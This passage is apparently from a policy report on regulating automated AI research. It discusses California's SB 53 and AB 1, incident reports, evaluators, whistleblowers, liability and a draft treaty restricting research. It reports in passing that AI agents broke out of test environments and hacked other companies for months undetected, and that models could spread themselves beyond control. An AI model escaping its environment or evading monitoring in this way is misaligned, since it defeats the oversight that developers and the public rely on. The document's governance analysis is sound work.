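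How much this matters depends on what it takes to find better methods. If a small team with a few hundred chips can get a year or two ahead of the leaders, the gap is serious. If it takes huge numbers of experiments or AI researchers, any company that gets that far ahead will probably spend enough to meet the test.

A size test can also cover large companies whose models are harmless. The sample law reduces this problem by counting only research on broadly capable AI, so it would exempt a bank that spends $1 billion on fraud detection but still cover a big company with mediocre chatbots. Covering such a company seems acceptable if it only has to file a few reports, but much less so if it needs a licence to operate. Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing may protect established companies from competition, and that any rules about internal procedures can turn into box-ticking.

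Companies might also divide their research among subsidiaries to keep each one below the limit. American banking and employment law already deals with this by treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such splits to be especially obvious in AI, where few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

### The first year of the state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in 2026, so there is now some experience with duties like these. It mixes the two approaches, since a company's revenue matters only if it has a model above the compute threshold. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), the law sets no particular safety standards. Companies explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and the state holds them to what they write.

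New York and Illinois have adopted the same basic combination of transparency, safety plans and incident reports. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws also anticipate action by Congress. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that developers can meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards.

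In their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to get evidence before committing to stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues consider the law a critical first step, but find that California still needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to the possible full automation of AI research.

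The checking has barely begun, so SB 53 has relied mostly on trust for at least its first year. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the state until May 2027 to publish the criteria for the safety organisations and until December 2027 to set up the auditor scheme.

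Incident reporting has also been disappointing. According to the official page for a new bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold. Companies voluntarily disclosed much of what the public knows about AI systems escaping control.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more than testing before release. Companies that sign it commit to describing how they intend their models to behave, according to a summary on GovAI's publications page, and Goemans and colleagues note that the code also calls for monitoring after release. That monitoring could reveal abilities that customers add with better tools, but not much about a model that a company uses only for its own research.

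### What AB 1 would change

Bauer-Kahan introduced California bill AB 1 on December 7, 2026. It would rewrite SB 53 and add outside evaluators, emergency powers and stronger enforcement.

| | SB 53 | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research |
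| Internal use of models | Company sends its risk assessments to the state | Company must assess each frontier model before using it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Report within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Outside evaluators | Not required | Assigned by the state to work inside large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | Issued by the Office of Emergency Services |

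The change from revenue to research spending matters because a company could spend billions on automated research before it had anything to sell. SB 53 would apply only its lighter duties to such a company, while AB 1 would apply the full set. But AB 1 still has a compute threshold, so a company whose models all stayed below 10²⁵ operations would be exempt regardless of its budget.

The bill has a decent chance of passing. According to Mowshowitz, the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and the attorney general is a sponsor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems, and the text could still change a lot before a vote.

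### Reports on automation and internal use

When a company moves chips from serving customers to running AI researchers, the most direct way for a government to find out is to make the company report it. These reports could focus on the indicators discussed earlier, such as the share of compute that runs AI researchers.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. They normally do this every three months. But these assessments needn't include any figures on automation, so a company could comply without revealing that AI had taken over most of its research. In November, the Governor of California recommended transparency into automated research. AB 1 moves toward this by treating recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, which companies would then have to assess.

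AB 1's requirement to assess models before internal use could matter even more, because a company may use a model for its own research long before releasing it.

These reports are only as good as the company's measurements and its willingness to share them. Anthropic's private risk report gave a higher estimate of how much AI had sped up its research than the public version did. This suggests that confidential reports may be more candid, but outside researchers can't check them.

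### Incident reports

Incident reports would show how well companies control the AI systems they use. If a company reports that AI agents doing research broke out of a test environment, officials have a reason to examine its safeguards before it gives the agents more work.

SB 53 requires little detail in incident reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a report must include the nature and date of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. The state can share reports with the legislature, the federal government and other agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. Other companies may therefore not learn from a mistake unless an official decides to warn them.

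AB 1's wider definition would cover incidents like those of summer 2026, and its shorter deadline would matter if research sped up. But a deadline helps only once a company has noticed the problem. The September executive order describes AI agents that worked to hack other companies, in some cases for months without being detected. A company with poor monitoring would have less to report than a careful one, so officials shouldn't treat few reports as evidence of safety.

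### Evaluators and auditors

An evaluator working inside a company can test unreleased models, interview researchers and see how the company divides its chips. METR's visit to Anthropic showed the value of such access, but it also showed the limits, because Anthropic dropped a planned check of its compute use partway through. An evaluator with legal rights could have insisted on the check.

Permanent evaluators would also be faster. METR needed about two and a half people for eleven weeks, which would be far too slow if progress sped up sharply. An evaluator who already knew the company's systems and had continuous access to its records could notice a change within days.

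The assessments would need few people. If each took as much work as METR's, doing three a year at each of five companies would take about nine full-time staff. It may be harder to find people who understand frontier research and to keep AI companies from hiring them away.

A Massachusetts Senate proposal would make big AI developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. It has put Anthropic at odds with other big technology companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. A four-month interval is reasonable at today's pace of research, but would be much too long if research sped up sharply. Evaluators might also go easy on the developers that hire them, to keep their contracts.

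Under AB 1, the state would assign the evaluators, which would remove much of that conflict of interest. The same issue arose with Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model based on an independent evaluator's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the government would probably see inside the company only through an evaluator the company had chosen.

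Auditors have the narrower job of checking whether a company did what the law or its own safety plan requires. They could confirm, for instance, that it tested a model before using it for research. This works well if the requirement is specific. If a company has promised only to "consider" the risks of automation, an auditor can confirm that it did so but will learn almost nothing about the research. California's recommendations would address this by having the state set baseline standards. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes minimum standards for the auditors themselves, but Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

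### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company deliberately leaves out of its reports. A researcher might know that a project labelled "customer service" is really improving the next model, or that managers chose an easy test to keep the measured speed-up below a safety threshold. An inspector with power sensors or computing logs might never discover either.

SB 53 forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But its main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An ordinary engineer may be the first to notice that AI agents have taken over a team's research, but may have much weaker protection. AB 1 would strengthen these protections, and legislators should make sure they cover anyone who works on research or computing, including contractors.

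Automation could make whistleblowing less reliable. Hiding a project from the government is difficult when hundreds of people work on it. If AI systems do most of the work, only a few people may understand what is happening, and they are likely to be senior staff with a lot to lose. Governments therefore have a reason to set up the other checks while large human teams still do much of the research.

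### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, whereas the other tools give officials information. It doesn't require anyone to predict which ability will be dangerous or how much compute a model will need to develop it. A company that trained a harmful model with 10²⁴ operations would face the same claim as one that used a hundred times as many. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents.

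American companies already have a general legal duty to take reasonable care. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have spelled out that duty for frontier developers and let the attorney general seek damages when a breach caused a disaster. SB 53 is weaker. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that its sponsors gave up safety and liability provisions to get it passed. Some legislators now want to go further than SB 1047. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports a proposal for criminal liability when a developer's model escapes human control.

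Liability works best for harms that are moderately large and easy to trace, such as a break-in by a company's own agents. If a catastrophe cost more than the company was worth, its owners would bear only part of the loss, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't make them careful enough. Victims also have to show that the company caused the harm, which would be difficult if somebody had modified a downloaded model. And courts are slow, so liability can influence a company's decisions beforehand but can't stop a fast acceleration once it starts.

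### What if the company hides something?

Most of these tools still depend on what the company measures. A company that has never measured how much AI speeds up its research cannot report it. Governments can partly fix this by specifying the measurements, as they do in accounting. They also need ways to catch a company that measures properly and then misleads them.

Rules on companies can penalize misleading claims. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to have the law's heavier duties, and OpenAI spent as much on research and development compute about every two hours in 2024. A fine tied to revenue would be a much better deterrent. Even then, companies could mislead without saying anything clearly false. For example, a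 company whose research is going 1.9 times as fast because of AI could truthfully say that AI has "not yet" doubled its speed.

Inspection rights help with that problem, because officials can read the underlying records instead of arguing about the wording. AB 1's emergency orders could require a company to disclose information about a serious incident. For research automation, officials would also need routine access, since there may be no incident to justify an order.

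The best protection is probably to compare sources that a company would find hard to falsify together. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips reports that 60,000 of them serve customers. At 500 tokens a second each, those chips could produce about 2.6 trillion tokens a day. If billing records show that customers received only 1.3 trillion, as many as 30,000 chips may be doing something else, which is enough to run 300,000 AI researchers at ten per chip. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as spare capacity for busy hours, but evaluators would know to ask about it, and a whistleblower might be able to explain it.

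Such comparisons are powerful only if the sources are independent. Three independent checks, each with a 50 percent chance of exposing a deception, would together have an 88 percent chance. If all three relied on the same falsified computing logs, the chance would stay close to 50 percent.

Governments also need people who can understand the evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect technical competence to stay scarce in government, which is one reason they would focus on a few large companies. AB 1 provides for a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. At the federal level, OpenAI has proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The same proposal would write the main state laws into federal law and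 then stop states from making their own, so the federal centre would have to be good enough to take the states' place.

Governments will have to compete with AI companies for these people. By the time Carnegie published its report on SB 53, one of its writers had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another had joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group had gone to OpenAI.

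## Can governments restrict the research itself?

Reports and audits can show a government that software is improving quickly, but they don't slow the improvement. Some researchers therefore propose banning work that makes AI more capable, at least until someone knows how to do it safely. A ban would directly target the discoveries that make compute thresholds less effective, but governments would have to control what people study as well as what they build.

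### A halt that covers more than chips

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they later decided they had to. The paper assumes a halt with three main parts. States would ban training runs above a compute threshold. They would gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or lets developers train a model across many small sites. People could keep using existing models, and states would check one another's compliance.

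Barnett lists 15 ways that governments could lose this option, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| What goes wrong | Examples | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of chips | Smuggling, new chipmakers, operators who fool the monitors | Difficult, except for failures of monitoring |
| Small training runs become dangerous | Better algorithms, new kinds of AI, training spread over many sites | Almost impossible for better algorithms and new kinds of AI, difficult for the rest |
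| Dangerous models already exist | A company trains or releases one, or a model spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Politics prevents a halt | Dependence on AI, lobbying, states that refuse inspections | Difficult for dependence on AI, easier for the other two |

Better algorithms get the worst rating because, although a government can seize smuggled chips or reopen talks about inspections, it can't make researchers forget a method or convince a rival that they have. Barnett says nobody knows how to prove even that a company has deleted a model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and a description of a method is far smaller and easier to hide than the model.

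Al Ramiah and colleagues would avoid research limits by having an expert panel revise the compute threshold as algorithms improve. This approach is much less intrusive at first, but the panel would have to keep lowering the threshold as long as research continued.

### What the draft treaty would ban

Barnett's halt is based on a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

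By the plan's figures, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an unmonitored group could barely reach the limit. But if algorithmic efficiency tripled in each of those years, the same chips could then train an equally capable model in about 81 days, which the research ban is meant to prevent.

The restrictions would cover research into methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips and better ways to make them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. An international body would decide whether states had to monitor or prohibit each type of restricted research. States could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research.

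The boundary would be hard to enforce. Suppose a team training a model to read X-rays finds a way to train it on a tenth as many images, and the method turns out to work on text too. The team would then have a prohibited result without having intended to do prohibited research. The treaty would require each country to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such accidents.

Each country would also have an agency that kept in touch with researchers whose work was close to what is restricted, and that punished violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done restricted research or worked on related topics, possibly with an official from the researcher's own country present. They could monitor where these people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum, and secrecy agreements would not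 bind them. In the 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions, Scher also suggests giving whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, as one American financial regulator does.

The treaty would allow up to 20 inspections of suspicious sites in each country per year, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection would need the consensus of a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Both would also run their own intelligence operations, which would partly make up for this weakness.

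### Why the plan depends on scarce researchers

Scher and colleagues think this could work because few people can advance frontier AI. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. David Luan, while head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to build a frontier model.

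Interviewing 5,000 people every three months would take 20,000 interviews a year. If each interviewer did 200 a year, 100 interviewers would be enough. Covering all 70,000 conference-goers at the same rate would take 1,400 interviewers. Two superpowers could easily afford either number.

The ban could be useful without stopping everyone. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and lost funding would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of effort, algorithms would then improve at 10 to 32 percent of their former speed, and a compute limit that would otherwise last 4.2 years would last 13 to 42 years. Scher calls the guess speculative, and criminal penalties would not deter a state's own secret programme.

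The calculation changes once AI systems can do the research. At ten AI researchers per chip, the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s could run 160 of them, more than the number of people Luan would trust. The treaty would let anyone own that many chips without monitoring. The owner could instead run 80 AI researchers on eight of the chips and use the other eight for experiments. About half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 study needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Officials would have almost nobody to interview and few potential whistleblowers.

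This assumes that the AI systems are as good as the best people, including at choosing what to try. That is probably not true yet, since METR's staff recently found no use for the evaluations that models designed. A hidden project might also eventually need to test its ideas at scale on a cluster that inspectors were watching.

Scher's first answer to automation is to stop developers from building AI systems that can do AI research. For example, a treaty could limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score badly on tests of AI research. That would have been easier a few years ago. Anthropic estimates that Claude already led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026.

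The same progress undermines the promise that people could keep using existing models. Barnett would allow this because today's models are not "catastrophically dangerous", but his definition of that term includes any model that substantially helps to build a dangerous successor. The best models of late 2026 may already meet that definition. If they do, inspectors would have to monitor model use from the first day of a halt, including on small groups of chips. Scher points out, however, that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

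### Keeping new methods secret

A government could instead leave research legal and try to stop the results from spreading. In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets would soon matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He thought protecting these secrets was more important than export controls on chips, and he believed a spy could learn many of them at a San Francisco party. *When the World's at Stake*, a 2025 War on the Rocks article, quoted a description of the leading laboratories as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese".

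Methods are harder to protect than models because a company can lock a model's parameters on a few servers, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and employees' memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain these methods. The experts consulted for the report thought that attackers at every level of skill could exploit people, for instance by getting an employee to reveal information in casual conversation.

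The report describes five levels of security. The lowest two are mostly good practice that any careful company could adopt quickly. The third adds formal classification of secrets, along with programmes to catch disloyal staff. The top two, meant to stop capable states, could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on travel. At every level above the lowest, the main principle is *compartmentalisation*, or giving each person only the information they need. This would slow a company's own research, because people would learn less from colleagues' failures.

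American law helps companies that want to keep their methods secret. It protects a method as a trade secret if the method is not generally known, its secrecy makes it valuable, and its owner takes reasonable care to protect it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the Economic Espionage Act makes stealing such secrets a crime. But these protections depend on the owner wanting secrecy, so the government would need another power to stop a company or university from publishing a dangerous method. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments may need to restrict publication of high-risk methods.

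Export law already covers some know-how. Under the American rule on *deemed exports*, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can require a licence even if nothing leaves the country. If the government added training methods to the list of controlled technologies, an AI company might need licences before discussing them with some of its own engineers. A narrow rule for a few exceptional methods might work, but officials would have to learn about each method before it spread.

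The leading companies already publish less than they used to. Partly in response, there is an effort to persuade academics to publish more, The Information reported in June. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) predicts that such secrecy could delay smaller developers, but that they would still catch up eventually as long as the field kept sharing some progress.

Secrecy can therefore give defenders more time before an ability becomes widely available. But it doesn't slow the company that holds the secret, and it adds to the problem of hidden internal models, which AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns about. Compartmentalisation makes this problem worse, because an employee who knows only a small part of a project is a less useful whistleblower.

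Governments can reduce the conflict by letting companies keep their training recipes secret while requiring confidential reports on test results and research speed. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that the computer security industry became more open despite years of making the usual complaint that disclosure harms innovation, and it does not seem to have suffered much.

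### Lessons from nuclear research and cryptography

Scientists began keeping nuclear secrets before governments required it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain enough of. The secrecy worked partly because few people had to cooperate and partly because of the German error.

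The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further. It made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. This doctrine is known as "born secret". In 1979 the government used the law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published related material.

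Secrecy is only part of the reason that just nine countries have nuclear weapons. Anyone who learns how a bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants, so control of materials backs up control of knowledge. Software-led progress weakens the equivalent backup in AI, control of chips, because each improvement reduces the number of chips needed to use the next one.

Cryptography is a closer comparison, since its methods run on ordinary computers and people outside government often discover them. Until 1996, the United States treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, needed a licence to publish it and sued. A federal court agreed that his code was a form of speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so it doesn't settle the law for AI. Strong encryption spread around the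 world despite the export controls.

Frontier AI is somewhere between these two cases. Using the most important methods fully still takes thousands of chips, so a leaked method is less useful to an amateur than a leaked encryption program was.

Governments may find it easier to copy a less well-known nuclear precedent. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each to work on something else would cost $5 billion a year, about what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

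### The case against restricting research

In the United States, the Constitution may prevent many restrictions on AI research. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing this research as a *prior restraint*, which judges presume illegal. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It could show what a hydrogen bomb does, but it can't show what superintelligence would do in the same way. Mark and Scher think a ban could survive if it were tied to hard evidence of danger. They are more optimistic about licences for releasing models, because courts have often upheld rules on what software does.

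Research bans could also enable repression. The 28 verification measures that Scher lists include software that monitors researchers' devices, sting operations and lie detectors. Scher acknowledges that governments could use some of these measures to suppress political opponents or legitimate science. Scher and colleagues argue that having no treaty would be worse, because control of superintelligence might then fall to between one and ten people. They propose narrow legal powers and international oversight, but these safeguards would be weakest in countries where the government already controls the courts.

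A halt would also delay the benefits of AI, perhaps for decades. Better general-purpose models could help find medicines or make dangerous work safer, and the exemption for particular applications would preserve only some of those benefits. Barnett thinks safer development is worth some delay. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. Their argument is strong if the risk is anywhere near that high, but somebody who thinks it is one in ten thousand could reasonably conclude that a ban lasting decades would sacrifice far too much.

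States that cheat could gain an advantage over those that comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the time available to respond as the time a cheating state needs to catch up, minus the time needed to put a response into effect. If catching up takes 18 months and a response takes six, the other states have 12 months. If AI researchers halve the catch-up time to nine months, only three months remain. Cooperation breaks down when this margin becomes too short, and how short that is depends on what each side could gain and the cost of monitoring.

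The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would rely on intelligence and whistleblowers to catch cheating early, and would allow sabotage or military strikes on data centres if sanctions and other pressure failed. Barnett argues that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI development would also be frightened enough to enforce the rules. That is plausible when the cheat is a small country, but it is much harder to imagine the United States or China bombing the other's data centres on the evidence of a few intercepted messages. Stopping alone would not solve the problem either, since Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

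The treaty could also slow the safety research it is meant to allow time for. Its restrictions would end only after researchers had built up years of success in making AI safe, but much of that work overlaps with making AI more capable. A comment on the LessWrong post *on closed door ai safety research* gives the example of *scalable oversight*, which aims to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves but can also help improve those systems. Such projects could continue under the treaty as monitored research. Scher suggests that researchers register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication, with software doing most of the checking to avoid long delays.

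Even a fast review process wouldn't give safety researchers newer models to study. Researchers also couldn't have much more capable AI systems do the safety research for them, as some companies hope to, because a model that can do that work can probably do prohibited research too. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems might not be good enough to solve the problem or trustworthy enough to be given it, and that relying on them would be a reckless gamble. They would rather accept slower safety research by people, who would have much longer to finish it under a halt.
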